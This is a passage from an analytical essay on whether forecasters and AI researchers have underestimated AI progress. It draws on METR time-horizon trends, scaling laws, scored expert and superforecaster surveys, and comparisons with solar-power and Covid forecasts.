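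In this version, the basic component passed its inflection point in November 2024, and the reasoning component was due to do so in June 2026. The projection stayed close to METR's seven-month trend until July 2026, so early results were little help in choosing between them. After both inflection points, each component can at most double, so the time horizon can at most quadruple. The seven-month trend gives about six hours for June 2026, which puts the model's ceiling at no more than about 24 hours. GPT-6 Astra's time horizon of a work week is well above that. Either the two-part model was wrong or there has been a further breakthrough. The paper explicitly left open the possibility of such a breakthrough, which makes the model hard to refute.

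Ge and colleagues said they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts were, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. They were right that the data couldn't rule out a plateau, but the data also couldn't show where growth would level off. METR gives the same reason for not fitting logistic curves, since small differences in the data before growth slows produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

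*METR Time Horizons* used a different method to predict a slowdown. It argued that growth had sped up because companies were rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, in which models practise tasks and learn from the results. Once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of all computing power, it could no longer grow so much faster than the total, so progress would probably slow in 2026 or 2027. The pace had not slowed by November 2026, near the end of the first of those years. Unlike the fitted curve, this forecast also gives a cause that anyone can check.

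### What does a longer time horizon mean?

The way progress is measured can also create or hide a bend in a trend. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a human needs to do it. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the shape of this relationship from the data. They found that difficulty rose roughly linearly over most of the range but hardly at all between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

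Their method predicted AI models' success on tasks left out of the fitting better than METR's did. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, from about the time of GPT-4. They don't dispute the exponential growth. When they estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time, and rescaled the results, the values were almost identical to METR's horizons. The flat stretch can't explain why the sigmoid paper failed, because the models that disproved it had horizons of many hours.

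The flat stretch matters more for future horizons, because difficulty may not keep rising in a straight line for tasks longer than the roughly 30 hours that the data covered. If month-long tasks are hardly more difficult than week-long ones, horizons could jump even if AI models improve little. If they are much more difficult, the chart could show a plateau while models keep improving at the same pace. A forecaster might then correctly predict a bend in the chart but be wrong about how fast AI is improving.

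By May 2026 METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its November update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), who also say in the full title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

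Horizons are also much shorter on everyday work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's chart with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. The chart implied that the best models on 1 September 2026 could complete 26.7-hour tasks with 80% success. That was 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate, which works out at about 12 minutes. Naam had to infer the 26.7-hour figure from other benchmarks, and some of the internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone. But with a gap this large, a forecast about "AI progress" can be too low on one measure and too high on another.

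### Lindy's law

Alexander offers a rule for people who don't know what drives a trend. Under Lindy's law, they should expect it to last about as long again as it has lasted already. The reasoning is that we are probably looking at the trend at an ordinary moment in its life, neither just after it began nor just before it ends. If every point in its life is equally likely, a trend that has lasted a years has a chance of

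a / (a + s)

of lasting at least s years more.

Alexander dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, which made it seven years old when he wrote in May 2026. For that age, the formula gives a 2/9 chance, or about 22%, that the era would end within two years. He writes that the trend should continue for another seven years "on average", but seven years is the median. The mean is infinite, because the formula leaves a 10% chance of the trend lasting at least another 63 years and a 1% chance of it lasting at least another 693.

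The estimate from Lindy's law depends heavily on when the trend is taken to have begun. Counting from the deep learning breakthroughs of 2012 gives a 12.5% chance that the trend will end within two years, while counting from the first reasoning model in September 2024, as Ge and colleagues do, gives about 55%. Lindy's law can't show which starting date is right, because that requires knowing enough about the causes to tell whether these were separate trends or parts of a single one.

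The formula assumes that we are observing a trend at an ordinary moment, which is also doubtful. People pay most attention to a trend once it has become impressive, which may be late in its life. In 1965 the era of jet speed records was 20 years old and, by the formula, had only a 5% chance of ending within a year, but the record rose just 6% more and then stopped. The steep fall in sequencing costs ended after about four years, just as a manufacturer was promising that it would continue. These two cases were chosen because the trend ended, so they prove no more than Alexander's three. A fair test would need a sample of trends collected without regard to how they turned out.

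Sandberg and colleagues think this kind of reasoning can help estimate when a trend will bend, if its starting date is known, but they advise caution and cite published criticism of it. They reject it for estimating the level of an S-curve, because such a curve spends most of its time near zero or near its ceiling and is unlikely to be halfway up at a random moment. This is a reason not to assume by default that growth has just reached its midpoint.

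Exponential growth also eventually reaches a limit, so a long run of it can be a reason to expect the end sooner. If time horizons grew tenfold a year for seven more years, starting from a 40-hour working week, AI models would complete tasks that take a person 200,000 working years. It is hard to say what such a task would be, let alone how METR would time a human doing it. AI might go on improving for that long, but its measured time horizon almost certainly can't keep growing at that rate.

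Alexander recommends Lindy's law only where people are truly ignorant, and argues that anyone who predicts an early plateau should either present a model of the causes or accept the law. Lindy's law gives a seven-year-old trend only a 58% chance of lasting five more years, so anyone much more confident that it will continue also needs a model of the causes.

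## What does the forecasting record of AI experts show?

AI experts underreacted to deep-learning scaling before 2020 only if they had evidence of it and ignored that evidence in their forecasts. Most of the published evidence appeared between December 2017 and January 2020. The best-known survey of AI researchers took place in mid-2016, so its respondents can't have ignored those papers, although some may have noticed the trend in their own work.

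### What could people see before 2020?

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimated the computing power used to train well-known AI systems, measured in total arithmetic operations. It grew 300,000-fold, or about tenfold a year, between AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from 2017. If it had doubled every 18 months, it would have grown only 12-fold, according to the analysis quoted in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018).

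These figures measure the computing power used to train AI systems, not what the systems could do. OpenAI warned against being confident that the growth would soon stop, but also wrote that past trends couldn't show how long it would last. Cost was an obvious limit. The largest training runs used hardware worth a few million dollars, and the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware. Spending that started at $5 million and grew tenfold a year would reach $1 trillion in a little over five years. Later researchers counted more systems and estimated a doubling time of about six months between 2012 and mid-2021, compared with OpenAI's three and a half months. Either growth slowed after 2018 or OpenAI's selection of systems had made it look faster than it was.

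A second line of research measured how much AI systems improve with more data. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, trained models for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on larger and larger samples. In all four fields, the error followed a power law,

error = a × m^(−b)

where m is the number of training examples, and a and b are constants for each task. Theory had suggested that b would be at least 0.5, but the measured values were mostly between 0.07 and 0.35. For image classification, b was 0.31, so halving the error took about nine times as much data. For models that predict the next word, b was only 0.066, and halving the error would take about 39,000 times as much. The regularity was good news for anyone hoping to improve AI by making it bigger, but a reader could also have concluded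 that language would improve slowly.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* extended this work to much larger ranges. An earlier paper, *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019), had predicted error from data and model size together. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, then varied model size, data and computing power, and measured the loss. This is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the piece of text that actually comes next, so a better model has a lower loss. When developers choose the best model size for their budget, the loss falls with computing power C as

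L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

where C₀ is a constant. Ten times as much computing power lowers the loss by 11%. If computing power really grew tenfold a year, the loss would fall by 44% in five years.

Nobody knew what a model with a 44% lower loss could do. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether a lower loss would improve performance on useful tasks, and suggested that smooth improvement in the loss might hide sudden changes in ability. They saw no sign of the trend levelling off, but noted that it eventually must. Their equations contradicted each other for models of about a trillion parameters, though that figure could be off by a factor of ten in either direction.

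None of these papers gave a date for human-level AI. To get one, a forecaster would have had to predict how fast spending would grow, work out how a model's loss relates to its abilities, and decide what loss corresponds to human performance. The papers had no data on the last two.

Extrapolating from what AI could already do wasn't much help either. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, reproduces a 2016 table in which the AI researcher Andrew Ng listed what AI could do. The table doesn't include answering questions, generating images, programming or mathematics. Erdil thinks extrapolation works for tasks that AI can already do to some degree, but that for other tasks forecasters should reason from what the human brain needs to do them.

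Erdil's own calculation relies heavily on judgement. It assumes that researchers must search for an algorithm as good as the brain's, and that the search will take between 10^30 operations (the top of Erdil's range for what they have used so far) and 10^45 (an upper limit for what evolution could have used). If the number needed is equally likely to fall in each of the 15 tenfold steps between those figures, and the total used rises a thousandfold, or three steps, by 2030, the chance of success by then is 3 in 15, or 20%. Erdil halves this to allow for errors in the model, then argues that the true chance is significantly higher than 10% because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

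### The 2016 survey of AI researchers

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a mid-2016 survey of 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, about a fifth of those contacted. The researchers estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to proving theorems, and when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. On average, they gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance of arriving within nine years and a 50% chance within 45.

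In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Scott Alexander graded the milestones seven years later and called the experts' overall performance "just right". They expected six milestones too early and six too late. The only outcome outside their 90% ranges was that AI still couldn't beat the best human players at the video game Angry Birds.

The table compares the median dates in the survey paper with those Alexander used and with the answers to a 2022 repeat of the survey.

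| Milestone | 2016 forecast, Grace and colleagues | 2016 forecast, Alexander | 2022 forecast | Reached by 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple Python programs | 2024 | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2026 | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Beat the best humans at Angry Birds | 2019 | 2020 | 2024 | no |
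| Fold laundry | 2022 | 2021–22 | 2027 | no |
| Match the best students in the Putnam maths contest | 2050 | 2051 | 2027 | no |
| Prove theorems fit for top journals | 2059 | 2066 | 2037 | no |

The two sets of 2016 dates differ because there is more than one way to combine the answers. Half the questions asked for the year in which a milestone would have a given probability, and the other half asked for the probability by a given year. The forecast for the history essay, Alexander's main example of accuracy, is exactly right by one set of dates and three years too late by the other. Ten of the milestones that Alexander counts as reached came by the date in the survey paper, nine of them before it and one in the same year. Angry Birds, laundry and the strategy game StarCraft were overdue.

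This tally makes the experts look more pessimistic than they were, because most of their dates had not yet arrived. In 2023, a milestone forecast for 2026 could count as early but not yet as late. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* (Levermore, 2023) avoids this problem by scoring the probabilities the experts gave. The Brier score is the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The median expert scored 0.19. Levermore judged that the experts had expected nine milestones by 2023, and that ten had happened.

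Levermore also tested how the experts would have scored with different dates. Making every milestone 1.5 times as far away would have worsened their score to 0.26, and bringing every milestone closer by the same factor would have worsened it to 0.27. So a reader in 2016 who shortened the forecasts by a third, on the theory that experts underestimate exponential trends, would have done worse than someone who answered 50% to everything. This result covers only milestones and dates that could be scored by March 2023.

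The errors also varied by subject, which an average over all 32 milestones would hide. In a review for the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper note that language and programming advanced faster than the experts expected, while games and robotics advanced more slowly. Much of the progress in language and programming came from large neural networks trained on text, so scaling may explain the difference.

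### The surveys of 2022 and 2023

The forecasts in the 2022 survey were much less accurate. Alexander counts nine milestones that AI had reached by 2023, all earlier than the experts predicted. The experts had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of being reached so soon.

No milestone could have been late at that point, because the earliest median date was 2024. Three of the nine, including the victory at poker, had happened before the survey began. The organisers had kept the old questions to compare the answers with those from 2016. Because the survey was about the future, respondents may have assumed that every question concerned something AI had not yet done.

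The five milestones that ChatGPT reached three months after the survey are better evidence. Respondents had expected them to take between four and ten years. But a single product reached all five, so they are much weaker evidence than five separate surprises would be. They do suggest that many machine learning researchers didn't know how good language models already were. Someone who works on robot arms, for example, may not follow progress in text generation.

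Alexander suspects that the accuracy of the 2016 forecasts was partly luck. In both surveys, respondents put easy-sounding tasks about three years away, medium ones five to ten years away and hard ones about 50 years away. If people choose a number of years that sounds reasonable, the accuracy of their forecasts will depend on when they are asked. Between 2016 and 2022, the date for the median milestone moved three years later, but it would have moved six years if respondents had repeated the same numbers.

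In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report this survey and a larger one from October 2023, with 2,778 respondents. They write that the respondents don't seem to be accurate forecasters across the range of questions. Only 7.6% had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than humans.

Forecasts about mathematics have since proved much further off. Respondents to the 2023 survey expected AI to prove publishable theorems, or solve a long-standing open problem, about 20 years after writing a bestselling novel, which puts both mathematical milestones in the 2040s at the earliest. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). The 2016 forecast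 of 2059 now looks decades too late, even though its milestone is stricter in one way, because the AI must prove theorems routinely and also choose which ones to prove.

### Professional forecasters

Skilled general forecasters underpredicted AI progress in a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, ran on the platform Hypermind in mid-2021. They predicted the best AI score by June 2022 on MATH, a set of problems from high-school mathematics competitions. The best model at the time of the contest solved about 7% of the problems. Planned Obsolescence reports that the forecasters expected about 13% and thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely. The actual score was 50%. The forecasters also expected 57% on MMLU, a test of professional and academic knowledge, and the best model reached 68%.

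Steinhardt's own expectations for MATH had been even lower than the contest's. No other AI researcher seems to have published a forecast beforehand, so the miss is mostly evidence about professional forecasters, although Steinhardt had the impression that most colleagues were less optimistic. The contest website also limited how much uncertainty forecasters could express. One participant in the discussion of *AI forecasting one year in* thinks this limit may have mattered for MMLU, but that the MATH result would very likely have been a surprise anyway.

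The scaling trend on MATH gave forecasters little reason to expect rapid progress. The researchers who created the test had found that accuracy rose very slowly with model size, and warned that substantial progress would require better algorithms as well as larger models. When the forecasters made their predictions, they had results only from models that answered without first working through the steps. According to the same discussion, later models wrote out their reasoning and compared several attempts. A forecaster who had carefully extended the available data would therefore probably have made a prediction that was too low as well.

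People learned from this miss. In mid-2022, Steinhardt published forecasts for the following year. The actual results fell at the 41st percentile of the forecast distribution for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, which is consistent with good calibration.

Later in 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on long-term risks for subject experts and superforecasters, who have strong records in earlier contests. Among the 169 participants it later scored on the 38 questions resolved by 2025, it found no clear overall difference in accuracy between the two groups. Both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and subject experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Planned Obsolescence cites Steinhardt's earlier view that machine-learning researchers in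 the tournament forecast results on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks reasonably well, while superforecasters continued to underestimate progress.

The tournament's forecasts of training costs may prove to be further off. Both groups expected the most expensive training run in 2030 to cost about $100–180 million, whereas in 2023 Cotra expected the largest run to cost more than $1 billion by 2025. The subject experts started with much higher figures and lowered them after discussion with the superforecasters. The discussion seems to have pulled the better-informed group towards the more cautious one, although discussion normally helps forecasters.

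### The 2025 survey

The AI Digest, an organisation that explains AI trends, surveyed a very different group. It collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, recruited mainly through social media and its newsletter. Most had some experience in AI, but usually no more than five years. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that helped to analyse the results. People who choose to follow AI this closely are the least likely to miss a trend.

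| Question | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
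| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

On the benchmarks, two forecasts were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high. Some people who explained their Cybench forecasts expected companies to avoid publishing high scores, since these would draw attention to the dangers of their models. Others thought the test was hard and did not extrapolate from past scores. Some forecasters expected SWE-bench Verified scores to climb quickly towards the maximum, but progress slowed before scores got that high.

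The revenue forecast was too low by a factor of 1.9, partly because the survey gave a figure for OpenAI from August 2024. By the end of the year, OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth from the outdated figure, while actual growth from the later one was 4.8-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the outdated figure accounts for about half the error and the underestimated growth rate for the other half. The growth error is more interesting because the forecasters were already extrapolating a fast trend, which then sped up.

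Forecasters in the survey also predicted whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than always answering 50%, but three related questions are too few to judge the forecasters' accuracy.

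These forecasters overestimated public concern about AI more than threefold. They therefore underestimated AI's commercial success and overestimated its political effect, while their benchmark forecasts fell between the two. People who expected high-level machine intelligence after 2030 did slightly better overall than those who expected it sooner, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

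*AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and makes progress much faster, also has a mixed record so far. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion. But OpenAI's valuation didn't reach $500 billion until October 2025, while the scenario had valuations that high by June. AI's estimated speedup of software research was also smaller than the scenario assumed, mainly because AI Futures Project had lowered its estimate for early 2025. The group was grading its own work, but it had little reason to invent these shortfalls.

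### Forecasts for 2026

The AI Digest's survey for 2026 can't be scored until the year ends, but some individual forecasts can already be checked. Cotra published 2026 predictions in mid-January, and Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* reports that by early March the forecast of METR's time horizon was clearly too low. Cotra had also predicted that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal. That seemed wrong after AI proved dozens of theorems, but Cotra found the result more ambiguous on closer examination.

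Cotra also forecast the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The best score was 154 in January and had been rising by 15.5 points a year, and Cotra expected it to reach 169 by the end of December. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, according to *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026). Cotra's forecast almost exactly continued the existing trend and was too low because progress sped up, so the miss can be explained without assuming that Cotra misunderstood exponential growth. The index and the time horizon measure much the same progress, so the two misses provide little more evidence than one would.

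Forecasts of events have a different track record from forecasts of benchmark scores. The State of AI Report, an annual review from an investor, makes about ten predictions for the following year and grades them in the next edition. Of 69 predictions made between 2018 and 2025, 33 came true, 13 were partly right and 23 failed. A prediction that something will happen within a year usually fails because the event comes later or not at all, so this record shows no sign that the forecasters routinely underestimated progress. However, they may have chosen bold predictions to make the report more interesting.

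### Did timelines move in a predictable direction?

Nobody can yet score forecasts of human-level AI, but the test of predictable revisions still applies to them. The table shows how the researchers' dates changed. The last column gives the date for full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

| Survey | 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 50% chance | 50% chance of full automation |
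|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2019 | – | 2060 | – |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |

The figures come from surveys by Grace and colleagues, except the 2019 figure, which comes from *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). That paper defined human-level AI a little more loosely, as machines that can do all or almost all tasks humans can do.

The dates moved unevenly, whereas they should have moved earlier in every survey if researchers had been slowly absorbing evidence for faster progress. The 50% date for high-level machine intelligence hardly changed in six years, then moved 13 years earlier in a single year. The date for full automation moved 28 years later before it moved 48 years earlier. Grace and colleagues also compared the dates for 18 individual tasks with those in the 2016 survey and found that 15 had moved later. Between 2022 and 2023,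 the dates for 21 of 32 tasks moved earlier.

A forecast date can move later without the forecaster having made an error, because time passes without the event happening. Suppose a forecaster correctly thinks that an event has a 5% chance of happening each year. The median date is then 13.5 years away. If the event hasn't happened after six years, the median is still 13.5 years away, so the date has moved six years later even though the forecaster has learned nothing surprising. A fair test should therefore use the probability that an event happens by a fixed date, and include events that did happen. The passage of time explains some of the delays in forecasts for individual tasks, but it can't explain much of the 28-year delay in the forecast for full automation, since almost nobody had expected full automation by 2022.

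Most respondents in each survey were new, so a change in the forecasts may reflect different respondents rather than researchers changing their minds. This seems unlikely for the 2023 survey, because researchers from the two original conferences gave much the same answers as the rest.

The forecasts also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In 2023, respondents who named the year for a 50% chance put high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. This 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year revision. Full automation should arrive at about the same time as high-level machine intelligence, yet respondents put it about 70 years later.

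The 13-year revision is still the best evidence of underreaction in these surveys. The 2022 survey ran from 12 June to 3 August. AI's score on MATH reached 50% that June, and the scaling laws had been public for more than two years. Yet the median date was almost the same as in 2016, and it moved only after ChatGPT made the progress obvious. Researchers who knew about the earlier results should have revised their forecasts at least partly before then, though one large revision could also be a reasonable response to one large surprise.

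Forecasts outside the surveys also moved earlier. On Metaculus, a forecasting website open to anyone, the median date for general AI fell from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025, according to figures cited by Grace and colleagues. That drop came after ChatGPT's release, when forecasters already knew they had underestimated language models. Two large revisions in the same direction give more reason to suspect systematic underprediction than one would, but they come from different groups answering different questions, and much of the second could be a response to new models that reason step by step.

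## Does the record elsewhere show that AI experts underreacted?

AI researchers barely changed their median date for human-level AI between 2016 and 2022, but the milestones they forecast in 2016 arrived early about as often as late. Because this direct record is mixed, people who think AI experts reacted too slowly often cite cases where the outcome is already known, usually solar power or the first weeks of Covid-19.

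### Who makes the comparison?

Piper's Vox article *Two ways to go wrong in predicting AI* describes two opposite mistakes. One is to keep insisting that an exponential is about to level off, as the IEA did with solar power. Piper thinks the agency would have done better to draw a straight trend line. Journalists made the same mistake in January 2020, when they told Americans that flu was a bigger threat than the coronavirus because far more people had it. The other mistake is to assume that growth is exponential when it isn't. Piper's example is a parent who projects a baby's early weight gain and concludes that the child will weigh 7.5 trillion pounds.

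Piper doesn't say which mistake AI forecasters are making. Piper thinks that foreseeing the growth of solar power required studying how manufacturers make panels and why costs kept falling, and that foreseeing the pandemic required estimating how contagious the virus was and whether the world could contain it. Piper thinks forecasting AI takes the same detailed work, and warns that superficial similarities between trends are misleading.

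PPC Land's *AI researcher challenges claims of development slowdown with exponential data* reports that in September 2025 Julian Schrittwieser, an Anthropic researcher who earlier worked on the Go program AlphaGo, compared talk of an AI slowdown with early reactions to Covid-19. Politicians, journalists and most commentators had played down the pandemic long after the exponential trend made its scale obvious. Schrittwieser extended METR's trend and expected models to work alone for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. Models reached eight hours sooner by METR's measure, which requires them to succeed only half the time. The newsletter Understanding AI notes that Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February, twice the estimate for the previous leader, GPT-5.2, released two months earlier.

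Matt Shumer, who runs the AI company OthersideAI, made a similar comparison for a general audience in *Something big is happening in AI* (2026). He thinks AI is now where the pandemic was in February 2020, when warnings seemed overblown. Pavón objects in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay* that the virus spread regardless of human institutions, while AI has to pass through markets, regulation, procurement and organisational inertia. This is a good reason to expect AI's economic effects to lag behind its abilities, but a weaker reason to distrust extrapolation, because solar power also depends on markets and regulation and still outgrew the forecasts.

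The pandemic comparisons are mainly about public opinion in 2025 and 2026. Schrittwieser criticized politicians and journalists for ignoring a trend that specialists could see, which is little evidence of whether specialists react too slowly. Solar power is a better comparison for that question because energy professionals made the low projections.

### The argument step by step

The full argument about AI experts has four premises and a conclusion:

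1. Experts in other fields tend to predict too little growth when a quantity is growing exponentially.
2. They do so for reasons that also apply to AI experts.
3. Before 2020, AI experts could see a comparable trend in their own field.
4. Their forecasts lagged behind that trend.
5. Their long timelines, meaning late expected dates for human-level AI, were therefore an underreaction.

Even if some of the premises are false, AI experts may have underreacted for reasons unrelated to solar power. In that case, the solar record would not be evidence that they did.

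### Do experts usually predict too little growth?

The best argument for this is that forecasters as different as the IEA, Greenpeace and climate modellers all projected too little solar power for years. Cost forecasts for wind, including offshore wind, were also too pessimistic.

The strongest objection is that people chose these cases because growth continued. The planners of cheap genome sequencing expected it a few years too early, and nuclear power fell short of its forecasts by a factor of ten. A fairer test would use one group's forecasts, made at one time, for several technologies. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes a test close to this, based on the institute's 2022 tournament.

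| Question | Superforecasters | Subject experts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability given to the AI results on four tests | 9.7% | 24.6% | all four happened |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, 2024 | $4.50 per kg | $3.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air, 2024 | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

Superforecasters expected too little progress in AI and far too much in climate technology. Subject experts made the same errors, and were further off than superforecasters on both climate questions. If forecasters generally underestimated technology, all of these forecasts would have been too low.

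A defender of the argument can reply that neither hydrogen nor air capture had a long record of exponential growth, and can narrow the claim to exponential trends that are already well established. The tournament gives this narrower claim some support, because individual forecasters failed to beat an algorithm that extended the current trend. But they also failed to beat one that predicted no change, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that forecasters generally expect too little change. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that both algorithms did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events.

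### Would the same causes affect AI experts?

Exponential growth bias is the best candidate for a general cause because experiments have found it in people from many backgrounds. Forecasters in any fast-growing field can also predict too little growth if they use out-of-date figures or neglect feedback loops, and both problems occur in AI. In one such loop, better models attract investment, which pays for still better models.

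However, several causes of the solar misses were specific to energy modelling, such as cost floors and the convention of holding policy fixed. Exponential growth bias is also weakest for the kind of question used in surveys of AI researchers. The Swiss students did far better when they estimated a date than when they estimated a number of cases. Researchers in the AI surveys estimate a date, or the probability of an event by a date, and don't have to compound a growth rate to answer.

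One survey result resembles the bias. In 2023, researchers who gave probabilities for fixed years expected high-level machine intelligence 17 years later than those who named a year. The students also made larger errors when the question fixed the date. But the two tasks have little else in common, and people often give different answers when a survey question is reworded, so this is only weak evidence of the bias.

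Some critics fault AI forecasters for how they reasoned rather than for misjudging growth. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky says that Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, had bad timelines and reached them by invalid reasoning. If Yudkowsky is right, AI experts did make a serious mistake, but it was the same mistake as the IEA's only if the faults in reasoning were the same.

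### Was there a comparable trend before 2020?

By January 2020, researchers had shown that the computing power used for the largest AI systems was growing about tenfold a year, and that models' errors fell smoothly as the models grew. Anyone who combined these findings could expect years of improvement, which is the strongest argument that the trend was visible at the time.

But these were trends in computing power and prediction error, and nobody knew how to convert them into abilities. METR's chart of task lengths, first published in 2025, most resembles the solar record. In episode 47 of the podcast AXRP (2026), METR's David Rein describes an "extremely robust" trend over roughly the past five years. The earliest model on the chart is GPT-2, from 2019, so an expert at the end of that year would have had only one data point, which is too few to show a trend. METR could draw the trend only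 in retrospect, whereas the IEA could look up each year's solar installations soon after the year ended.

The reception of GPT-3 is better evidence of underreaction, though it came a few months later. OpenAI posted the model's paper online on 28 May 2020. *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, an essay written two years afterwards, describes "much scoffing" at the waste of training a model over 100 times larger than GPT-2 for moderately better scores, and says the consensus was that the paper was disappointing. Its author had argued early on that larger models would keep improving, so this may be a biased account.

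The sceptics had a point about the scores, since under the scaling law published that January, a hundredfold increase in computing power lowers a model's loss by only about 21%. But they missed that a modest drop in loss could bring a large gain in ability. GPT-3's text was much better than GPT-2's, and Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* describes signs that GPT-3 captured concepts the smaller model could not. An expert who fully believed the trend in loss could still have been surprised by the gain in ability.

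Four years later, experts still disagreed about what the trend meant. In 2024 the newsletter AI Snake Oil argued that people had misunderstood the research on scaling, that developers were running out of high-quality text, and that there was "virtually no chance that scaling alone will lead to AGI" (artificial general intelligence). AI has improved enormously since then, but part of the improvement came from training models to reason step by step, not just from making them larger. The claim about scaling alone may therefore have been right, but anyone who read it as a forecast of slow progress was badly misled.

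### Did long timelines lag behind the trend?

The best evidence that AI researchers reacted late is that their median forecast date became much earlier only after ChatGPT's release, although the scaling results had been public since 2020. However, their 2016 forecasts of AI milestones were fairly accurate.

Long timelines don't by themselves show that someone ignored a trend. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that a forecaster can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still have long timelines, if they doubt that benchmarks tell us much about human-level AI. It describes this doubt as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that human-level AI is decades away. Faster-rising scores therefore wouldn't show that Erdil had underreacted. But in the survey that Epoch AI analysed, people who expected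 high-level machine intelligence before 2030 also tended to forecast higher scores, so timelines and expected scores are connected.

Forecasters have recently revised their views in both directions. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* explains that more than two-thirds of the improvement in reasoning models came from giving them more time to think. Developers couldn't repeat that gain without many more chips, so analysts came to expect slower progress. Then the models beat expectations. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and Codex 5.2 performed well above the author's expectations, which could have been ordinary variation, but Opus 4.6 then exceeded them again. Ajeya Cotra had the same experience and titled a March 2026 post *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

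The test of predictable revisions checks for repeated surprises of this kind. But these surprises come from a few individuals over a few months, the models came out in quick succession, and an earlier revision went the other way. These forecasters also knew METR's trend well and may differ from the researchers of 2016.

### Gigawatts and benchmark scores

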